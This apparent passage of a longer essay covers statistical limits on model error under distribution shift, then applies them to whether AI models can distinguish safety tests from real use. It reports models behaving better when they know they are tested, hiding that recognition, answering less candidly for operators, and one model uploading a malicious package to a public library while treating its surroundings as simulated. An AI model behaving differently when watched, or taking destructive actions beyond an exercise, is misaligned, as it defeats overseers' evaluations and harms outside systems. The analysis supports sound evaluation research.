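For those predictions, they train a domain classifier, which tries to tell unlabelled draws from P and Q apart. An earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, converts its error rate into a divergence:

2 × (1 − 2 × error rate)

The estimated divergence is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 2 for one that is always right. The formula is exact only for the classifier with the lowest error in the class being considered. A trained classifier usually has a higher error, which makes the estimate too low.

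Suppose the best rule has 60% accuracy, so D is 0.2, but training stops early and produces a classifier with 51% accuracy. For a model with a 5% error rate on P, and with λ = 0, the true limit on the error rate on Q is 25%, but an analyst using the 51% accuracy would compute 7%. An untrained classifier would have about 50% accuracy and give a limit of about 5%, which would wrongly imply that the error rate couldn't rise.

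The estimate of D can also be too low because the classifier is chosen from H itself, not from the disagreements between rules in H. Suppose P puts equal probability on the lower-left and upper-right corners of a square, and Q on the other two corners. A single straight line can classify at most three corners correctly, which gives an estimate of 0.5 for D. But a vertical and a horizontal line through the middle disagree on exactly the two corners in Q, so D is 1.

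Both papers note that the limit on the model's error requires an upper limit on the divergence, while the trained classifier provides only a lower one. Finding the best linear classifier isn't a practical remedy, because even approximating its error is NP-hard for arbitrary data.

The earlier paper also shows how the choice of features affects the estimate. Its model, which labels words with their grammatical roles, was trained on financial news and tested on medical abstracts. The table gives the results for three sets of features, with the domain classifier's accuracy calculated from the reported divergence.

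| Features | Divergence | Accuracy of the domain classifier | Model's error on medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million original features | 1.796 | 94.9% | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations learned from both kinds of text | 0.211 | 55.3% | 21.6% |

The random combinations made news and medicine hard to tell apart, but they also discarded information the model needed, so it fitted even its training text badly. With the original features, the domain classifier was almost always right, yet the model made fewer than half as many mistakes as it did with the random combinations.

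The estimated distance is more useful for comparing sources of training data than for limiting a model's error rate. In the review experiments, models trained on reviews of products that were easier to tell from clothing tended to make more mistakes on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the upper limit on the error rate was too high to be of much use.

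### Declining to answer some inputs

A model can be safe to use on Q without answering every input, provided it rejects the ones it might get wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues study a learner that receives labelled draws from P and unlabelled draws from Q. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and all other inputs are rejected. The aim is a low rejection rate on P and a low rate of wrong answers on the accepted inputs from Q.

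They limit rejections on P because no limit on Q is possible in general. If every input from Q is of an unfamiliar kind, the right response may be to reject all of them. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h, then looks for another rule in the class that matches h on the training draws but differs from it on more than a share ε of the test draws. If it finds one, it rejects every input where the two differ and searches again among the inputs that remain. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test draws, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

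The true labelling rule is one of the candidates, since it fits the training data perfectly. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test draws, the true rule would disagree with h on every draw h got wrong, and the search would continue. So when the search stops, h's error rate on the accepted test draws is at most ε.

Suppose each input is a number, the true rule labels inputs "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it, and every training example is a "no". The classifier h therefore labels every input "no". Suppose also that 5% of the test draws fall in a narrow gap between two training examples. A "yes" interval inside that gap would fit the training labels as well as h does, so Rejectron rejects the gap if ε is below 5%.

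Goldwasser and colleagues explain why an ordinary domain classifier isn't enough. A dense cluster of test draws can be so close to the training draws that no straight line separates the two, yet two lines that both fit the training labels can disagree about the cluster. They suggest this could happen with scans of a new lung disease, where each scan might pass as normal but many similar ones together would be suspicious.

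The formal guarantee takes a lot of data even for simple rules. For intervals, a million labelled draws from P and a million unlabelled draws from Q guarantee, with 99% confidence, an error rate of at most about 3.1% on Q and a rejection rate of at most about 1.5% on P. For a class with VC dimension d, the combined error and rejection rate shrinks like √(d/n), while the error of ordinary learning with P = Q and noise-free labels shrinks like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower decrease is unavoidable for some classes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 1% takes 10,000 × d draws instead of 100 × d.

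All of this assumes that the labelling rule belongs to the class and doesn't change. Rejectron also needs a perfect search for the rule with the fewest errors, which neural network training doesn't provide.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

To find algorithms that run efficiently, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the learner reject Q as a whole. The learner receives labelled draws from P and unlabelled draws from Q, and either rejects or outputs a classifier. In the basic version, one rule in the class labels both distributions correctly. The learner must then meet two conditions, each with high probability:

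- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts.

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), a learner may accept a Q that is very different from P, as long as its classifier is still accurate on Q.

One of their main theorems concerns halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the input's coordinates with a threshold. If inputs from P have d independent, normally distributed coordinates, there is a TDS learner whose running time and number of draws are both about:

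d^O(log(1/ε))

For any fixed ε this is polynomial in d, and the theorem makes no assumption about the inputs in Q.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, the boundary is a line through the centre, and the training data determines the line's direction to within one degree either way. The learner is then unsure only about inputs in two thin wedges, one at each end of the line, which contain about 1.1% of the draws from P. If the wedges also contain about 1% of the draws from Q, the classifier can be wrong on only about 1% of Q. The other 99% of Q may be anywhere else, so an ordinary two-sample test could detect a huge difference between P and Q that doesn't raise the classifier's error above that 1%.

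This method fails when the boundary is so far from the centre that every training example has the same label, because the training data then gives almost no information about the boundary's direction. The learner instead compares averages of products of a few coordinates under P and Q. If these averages match closely enough, few test inputs can lie far out in any direction, so it is still safe to give every input the same label.

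Other classes, such as monotone rules, are much harder. A yes-or-no rule is monotone if switching on a feature never changes its answer from "yes" to "no", as when an extra symptom never lowers a patient's risk. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for monotone rules on d yes-or-no features that are all independent and equally likely under P, any TDS learner with an error limit of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) draws from P or from Q once d is large enough. If 1,000 features are large enough, the minimum is about a trillion draws. Ordinary learning of monotone rules is also slow, but the exponent in its running time grows roughly like √d instead of d.

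In later work, *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) focus the test on the model that somebody plans to use. They test the largest increase, from P to Q, in that model's disagreement with any rule in a chosen set near it. If the true rule is in the set, the model's error can increase by no more than this amount. They give efficient tests for several classes and prove that the version covering all pairs of rules is hard to compute in general. Testing is separate from training, so someone who receives a finished model could run the test on their own data.

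*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if a method has to work for every training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets gives an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs, and vice versa. This holds even though rejecting a whole test set seems much cruder.

The harder direction starts with a learner that accepts or rejects sets of m test draws. If it accepts, its classifier can make a prediction for every input. If it often rejects, it can distinguish a set of m draws from Q from a set of m draws from P, and the hybrid argument turns it into a single-draw distinguisher with an advantage of order 1/m.

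That advantage is tiny, so the proof uses the distinguisher to divide the inputs into regions and runs the learner again in each one. If the learner accepts in a region, the procedure uses its classifier there. The procedure rejects inputs in regions where nearly all the probability comes from Q. In regions with almost no probability under Q, it can give any answer, since mistakes there hardly affect the error rate on Q.

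This result also shows that efficient TDS learning of halfspaces without assumptions about P would solve what was then a long-standing open problem, learning rules that join several "and" conditions with "or". The earlier theorem for halfspaces avoids this difficulty by assuming that the training inputs are normally distributed. The 2026 paper avoids it with an efficient method for halfspaces that lets the learner obtain labels for inputs of its own choosing before it receives the test set.

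### Testing with ten or fifty draws

These theorems don't cover ordinary neural networks, but a practical method called Detectron uses a similar idea. It checks how easily new classifiers can fit the original model's training data while disagreeing with that model on unlabelled test samples (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*).

Detectron trains a new classifier, of the same type as the model, to answer correctly on the training data and disagree with the model on the test draws. With N test draws, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so together they count for less than one training example. Detectron then removes the test draws on which the new classifier disagrees, trains another to disagree on the rest, and continues for up to five rounds. The statistic is the share of test draws on which at least one new classifier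 disagreed with the model.

The classifiers can disagree even without a shift, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times on unseen draws from P. They report a shift only if the disagreement on the real test draws is higher than in about 95% of those runs. A second version replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are.

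The experiments used the new CIFAR-10 images, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart-disease records from different countries. The table shows how often each method reported a shift at the 5% significance level, using 10 or 50 draws from the test data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 pictures | Tissue slides | Heart-disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a domain classifier | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
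| Deep kernel | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% | 9%, 27% |
| The model's class probabilities | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Entropy of several ordinary models | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% | 13%, 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 random test sets, so many have a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the domain classifier detected the shift no more often than its false alarm rate, even with 50 draws. Detectron does better partly because it doesn't have to split the test draws between training and testing, and because it can use what the original model learned from a large labelled dataset.

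If we labelled 50 new pictures and counted the mistakes of a model with VGG-16's error rates, we would expect about 3 mistakes without a shift and 7 with one. A test at the 5% level would need at least 7 mistakes to report a shift, and would detect this one about 62% of the time. Detectron did better without labels, probably because it can be easy to disagree with the model about a picture even when the model is right.

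A positive result therefore doesn't show how far the error rate has risen. A negative result with ten pictures isn't reassuring either, since Detectron missed the CIFAR-10 shift more than half the time at that sample size. Ginsberg and colleagues add that the method can miss harmful shifts if the model class is too limited, because the new classifiers come from the same class. Like every method that uses only unlabelled test inputs, it also can't detect a change in the labels alone.

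### One input in 100,000

A correct guarantee about the average error rate may still not be the one somebody needs. Suppose Q is the same as P except that one input in 100,000 is of a new kind, on which the model always fails. The total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.00001, so the model's error rate can rise by at most 0.001 percentage points, for example from 1% to 1.001%.

Even the best possible distinguisher would have an accuracy of at most 50.0005% on single draws. About 90% of samples of 10,000 draws from Q contain no input of the new kind, so no test can detect the difference from those samples. It takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Yet over a million uses, the model will receive about ten such inputs on average, and the chance that it receives none is about 1 in 22,000.

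Ten more mistakes in a million uses hardly matter for a program that sorts holiday photographs, since it already makes about 10,000 of the same kind. The average error rate is a good measure when mistakes are about equally serious and people can correct them.

The error rate is a poor measure when a few mistakes account for most of the harm. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $1 and a failure on the new kind of input costs $1 million. Over a million uses, the ordinary mistakes cost about $10,000 and the ten new failures cost $10 million. The transfer argument still works if we apply it to cost. If no single use can cost more than B, the average cost per use can rise by at most B times the total variation distance. Here that limit is $10 per use, compared with an average cost of about one cent before the shift.

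If even one failure would be unacceptable, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use. To keep that chance below 1% over a million uses, the new kind of input must appear less than about once in 100 million inputs. Showing this with 95% confidence by random sampling alone would take about 300 million draws with no cases. The failures can also all fall on a small group. If all the new inputs are scans from patients with one rare disease, the model fails every one of those patients, however low its overall error rate is.

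The methods that look only for harmful shifts don't solve this problem, because they also allow a small average error. For intervals, Rejectron's formal guarantee would require about 5 trillion draws from each distribution to lower its tolerance to 0.00001.

Knowing what to look for helps far more than a larger random sample. A tester who suspects that a model will do badly on a new disease can collect 100 scans of it and measure the model's error on those alone. If nobody knows what kind of new input will appear, a check on each input during use may still catch it. Suppose ten of a million inputs are of the new kind, and the check flags all of them along with one ordinary input in 1,000. A person would then have to review about 1,010 flagged inputs to find all ten.

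## Can an AI model recognise a test that its testers' classifier cannot?

A model can behave well in tests and badly in real use only if it responds to some difference between the two. One way to make tests trustworthy is therefore to make them so realistic that nothing distinguishes them from real use. But a classifier that scores near 50% at telling the two apart is weak evidence that the tests are realistic enough.

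Let P be the distribution of situations that a model meets in tests, and Q the distribution it meets in real use. A draw is everything the model has in front of it when it acts, such as a conversation or a long session of work on a computer. Bad behaviour, like deleting a user's files without permission, can then serve as a distinguisher, just as a model's mistakes did earlier. Its advantage is:

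rate of bad behaviour in use − rate of bad behaviour in tests

So if no rule the model could compute has an advantage above 0.02, a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests will misbehave in at most 3% of real situations.

The argument doesn't require the model to intend anything. If a model misbehaves only in sessions longer than ten hours, and no test lasts that long, session length distinguishes the sessions where it misbehaves from the tests. But the limit has to cover every rule that a program as large as the model could compute, and the testers' classifier is only one of these.

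### Random checks and rare failures

AI safety researchers discussed a version of this argument in 2020. Paul Christiano had proposed a way to make a model's forecasts follow human judgement. In its simplest form, people answer a random sample of the questions the model will face, and the model learns to predict their answers. It then answers the remaining questions, which come from the same pool, so P and Q are identical.

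A commenter objected that a model could still do harm without telling checked questions from unchecked ones. Suppose people check 1,000 answers, the model then answers 10,000 more questions, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. There is about a 90% chance that none of the checked answers is catastrophic, and about a 63% chance that at least one of the later answers is. Because the model is equally likely to fail on checked and unchecked questions, its behaviour distinguishes them with an advantage of exactly zero. Christiano agreed that random checks limit only the average quality of the answers, and that failures too rare to appear in training need another remedy.

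In a follow-up to the proposal, Evan Hubinger argued that the safety comes from checking a random share of the model's answers, even if the training data looks different from the data in use. If people choose which answers to check only after the model has given them, nothing in a question can reveal whether its answer will be checked. Random checking gives a valid estimate of the average error rate without any classifier. It helps less with irreversible actions, because the check comes after the action.

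Another problem raised in the discussion is that people collect their checked questions first, so later questions can refer to events that happened after the checked ones were collected.

### What the model knows and the classifier doesn't

Suppose testers choose their questions from a published list of 100,000 questions randomly sampled from real users. They train a classifier on 2,000 questions from the list and 2,000 new ones from real users. The classifier can memorise the 2,000 listed questions, which are 2% of the list, but it cannot distinguish the other 98% from new users' questions. Its accuracy on new draws is therefore at most about 51%.

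A language model may have read the whole list during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. If it remembers the list, it can tell tests from real use almost perfectly. The testers could not detect this from their score of 51%, even though that score would be correct.

Models sometimes recognise published tests. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

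Most clues are less specific than a list of questions. A model may already have learned what exam questions look like, how a working software project differs from an invented one, or which scenarios safety researchers like to write about. A classifier trained from scratch on a few thousand transcripts has to learn all of this from those transcripts. Pretrained networks had a similar advantage with the pictures in the CIFAR-10 case.

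### Using the model as the distinguisher

Testers can reduce this disadvantage by using the model itself, or a stronger one, as their classifier. They show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. This classifier can use everything it learned in pretraining and needs no labelled examples.

A model's score at recognising tests depends on the question it is asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 20 possible questions for *EvalDetectBench*, a tool for measuring this ability. On transcripts from two benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the transcripts' origin. Testers who had asked only the first question would have concluded that the model couldn't recognise these benchmarks.

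The judge also has to answer honestly. A model that recognises a test but doesn't report it gets the same score as a model that notices nothing. Li and colleagues write that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer honestly. They treat a model's score when asked as an upper limit on its ability to recognise tests, reasoning that a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. But if the model answers dishonestly or the question is poor, the score is only a lower limit, as it is for any other classifier.

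A judge model from another developer might report signs of a test that the tested model doesn't report. But the tested model may have trained in similar artificial environments, and the judge wouldn't have.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, where a model uses tools to carry out a task.

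For their own measurement, Li and colleagues used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and chose up to five questions separately for each judge. The 12 judges had AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

We can convert these figures into advantages. If the best cutoff on a judge's scores has an advantage of J, the AUC is at most:

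1 − (1 − J)²/2

An AUC of 0.89 therefore requires an advantage of at least 0.53. On this collection, a model with that ability could in principle misbehave 53 percentage points more often in real use than in tests, though the AUC does not show whether it does.

Part of the score may come from recognising who wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models each produce transcripts of real tasks and judge one another's. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. The test transcripts also contain many short questions and answers, while the real ones contain more long coding sessions, so a judge can do well by recognising exam-style questions.

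Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

### Tests built from real use

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, testers can start from real data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute did this with its own staff's sessions in Claude Code, a coding assistant. The institute had a language model summarise each session as a task, then ran the tasks again in a simulation where another model played the user and produced the tools' output. It then showed judges one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be the test. Most judges did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

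These were ordinary coding tasks. The institute mainly wanted to find out whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and the judges found the sabotage tests much easier to recognise, often citing the high stakes. The institute found no sabotage, but the near-chance scores can't support that result because they come from the ordinary tasks, not the sabotage tests.

Souly and colleagues argue that a recognisable task doesn't necessarily make a test unrepresentative, because high stakes would arouse the same suspicion in real use. This seems right if the real tasks are just as unusual. The judges would then need to compare simulated high-stakes research with the real thing, but the institute had no real examples to show them.

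*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method, which OpenAI tested on its GPT-5 models. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 gave signs of recognising a test.

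| Sign | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "test" when asked about the transcript | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasons about being in a safety test | 1.2% to 26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The judge's advantage in telling simulated conversations from real ones was therefore at most about 0.09, compared with at least 0.93 for traditional tests. OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to tell the two apart, but the experiment measured only how one model answered when asked and how often it raised the subject in its reasoning.

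Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also use the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance.

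Williams and colleagues had improved the simulator and the judge alternately over eight rounds, much as in GAN training. As with a GAN, the score shows only that the simulator can fool this judge. GPT-5.5 produced the simulated sessions. It is newer than the judge, GPT-5.4, and may notice things that the judge doesn't.

OpenAI can also compare its forecasts with what happens after release, which tests the conclusion directly. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. A judge that used only this behaviour to tell simulated replies from real ones would have an advantage of only 0.0003, or an accuracy of 50.02%, so a judge can score near chance even when a forecast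 is wrong by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Developers often look for statements such as "this may be a test" in a model's written reasoning. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* why a drop in such statements is hard to interpret. When the UK institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. Counting only those mentions would have suggested that the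 newer model recognised fewer tests.

Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, a linear classifier on these numbers could separate real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. But the two sets differ in topic and style, so the classifier may have relied on those differences. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the sets, but the model may not use that information to decide whether it is in a test.

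To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues needed to know when a model had recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The table gives the share of answers with the symbol.

| Source of the prompts | No hint about testing | System prompt calls it a test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
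| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model recognised exam questions almost every time, but it marked the harmful requests less often than it marked real conversations. Donnelly and colleagues then used three families of interpretability methods to try to predict the symbol from earlier activations. None could do so reliably, even though this model relied on conspicuous clues. A negative result from these methods is therefore not good evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

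### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model's advantage at telling tests from use limits how much its behaviour can differ between the two, but the actual difference may be much smaller. The difference is zero if the model recognises every test and behaves the same anyway.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures how a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. The experiment took a task on which Anthropic's models tend to cheat and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A classifier that sees only whether Fable 5.2 cheated can therefore tell prompts with the line from prompts without it with an advantage of 0.27. This was a quick experiment in a single environment,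 and it doesn't show whether the model would have recognised the test without the line.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a different pattern. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Stating only that the agent was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the test's purpose made a large one, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that recognises a test but guesses the wrong purpose can therefore look less safe than it is.

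Developers don't always report how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness, so a reader can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

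### Mistaking the real world for a test

Models can also make the opposite error. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave the models access to the real internet.

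In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test whether it could have recognised that they were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of tool output from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

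The evidence was therefore available and the model could interpret it, but in context it came to the opposite conclusion. This is a problem for any measurement in which a judge reads a transcript afterwards, because the judge's score may be very different from what the same model concludes while working.

Some bias towards assuming a simulation would be reasonable. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 hacking exercises are simulated, and a model sees something that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that it is on the real internet is still only about 5%. But a second, independent clue of the same strength raises that chance to about 71%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than two clues. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. It also suggests that training in so many simulations may incline models to assume they are in one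 whenever they are unsure.

The model's statements about its surroundings were a poor guide to its actions. When Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replies that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its original plan only when told unambiguously that the target was a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of the runs.

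The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic calls the effect small, but it is direct evidence that a model's answers about its situation aren't always candid. The company also withdrew part of its July account, which had concluded from the model's reasoning that the model believed it was in a simulation.

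Making tests harder to tell from real use wouldn't have prevented this. A model that takes harmful actions because it thinks nothing is real may take them in both tests and real use, and testers will see them only if their tests include the conditions that lead to them. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated. It was simulated in these runs, so the results don't show how often the models would make the same judgement about a real system.
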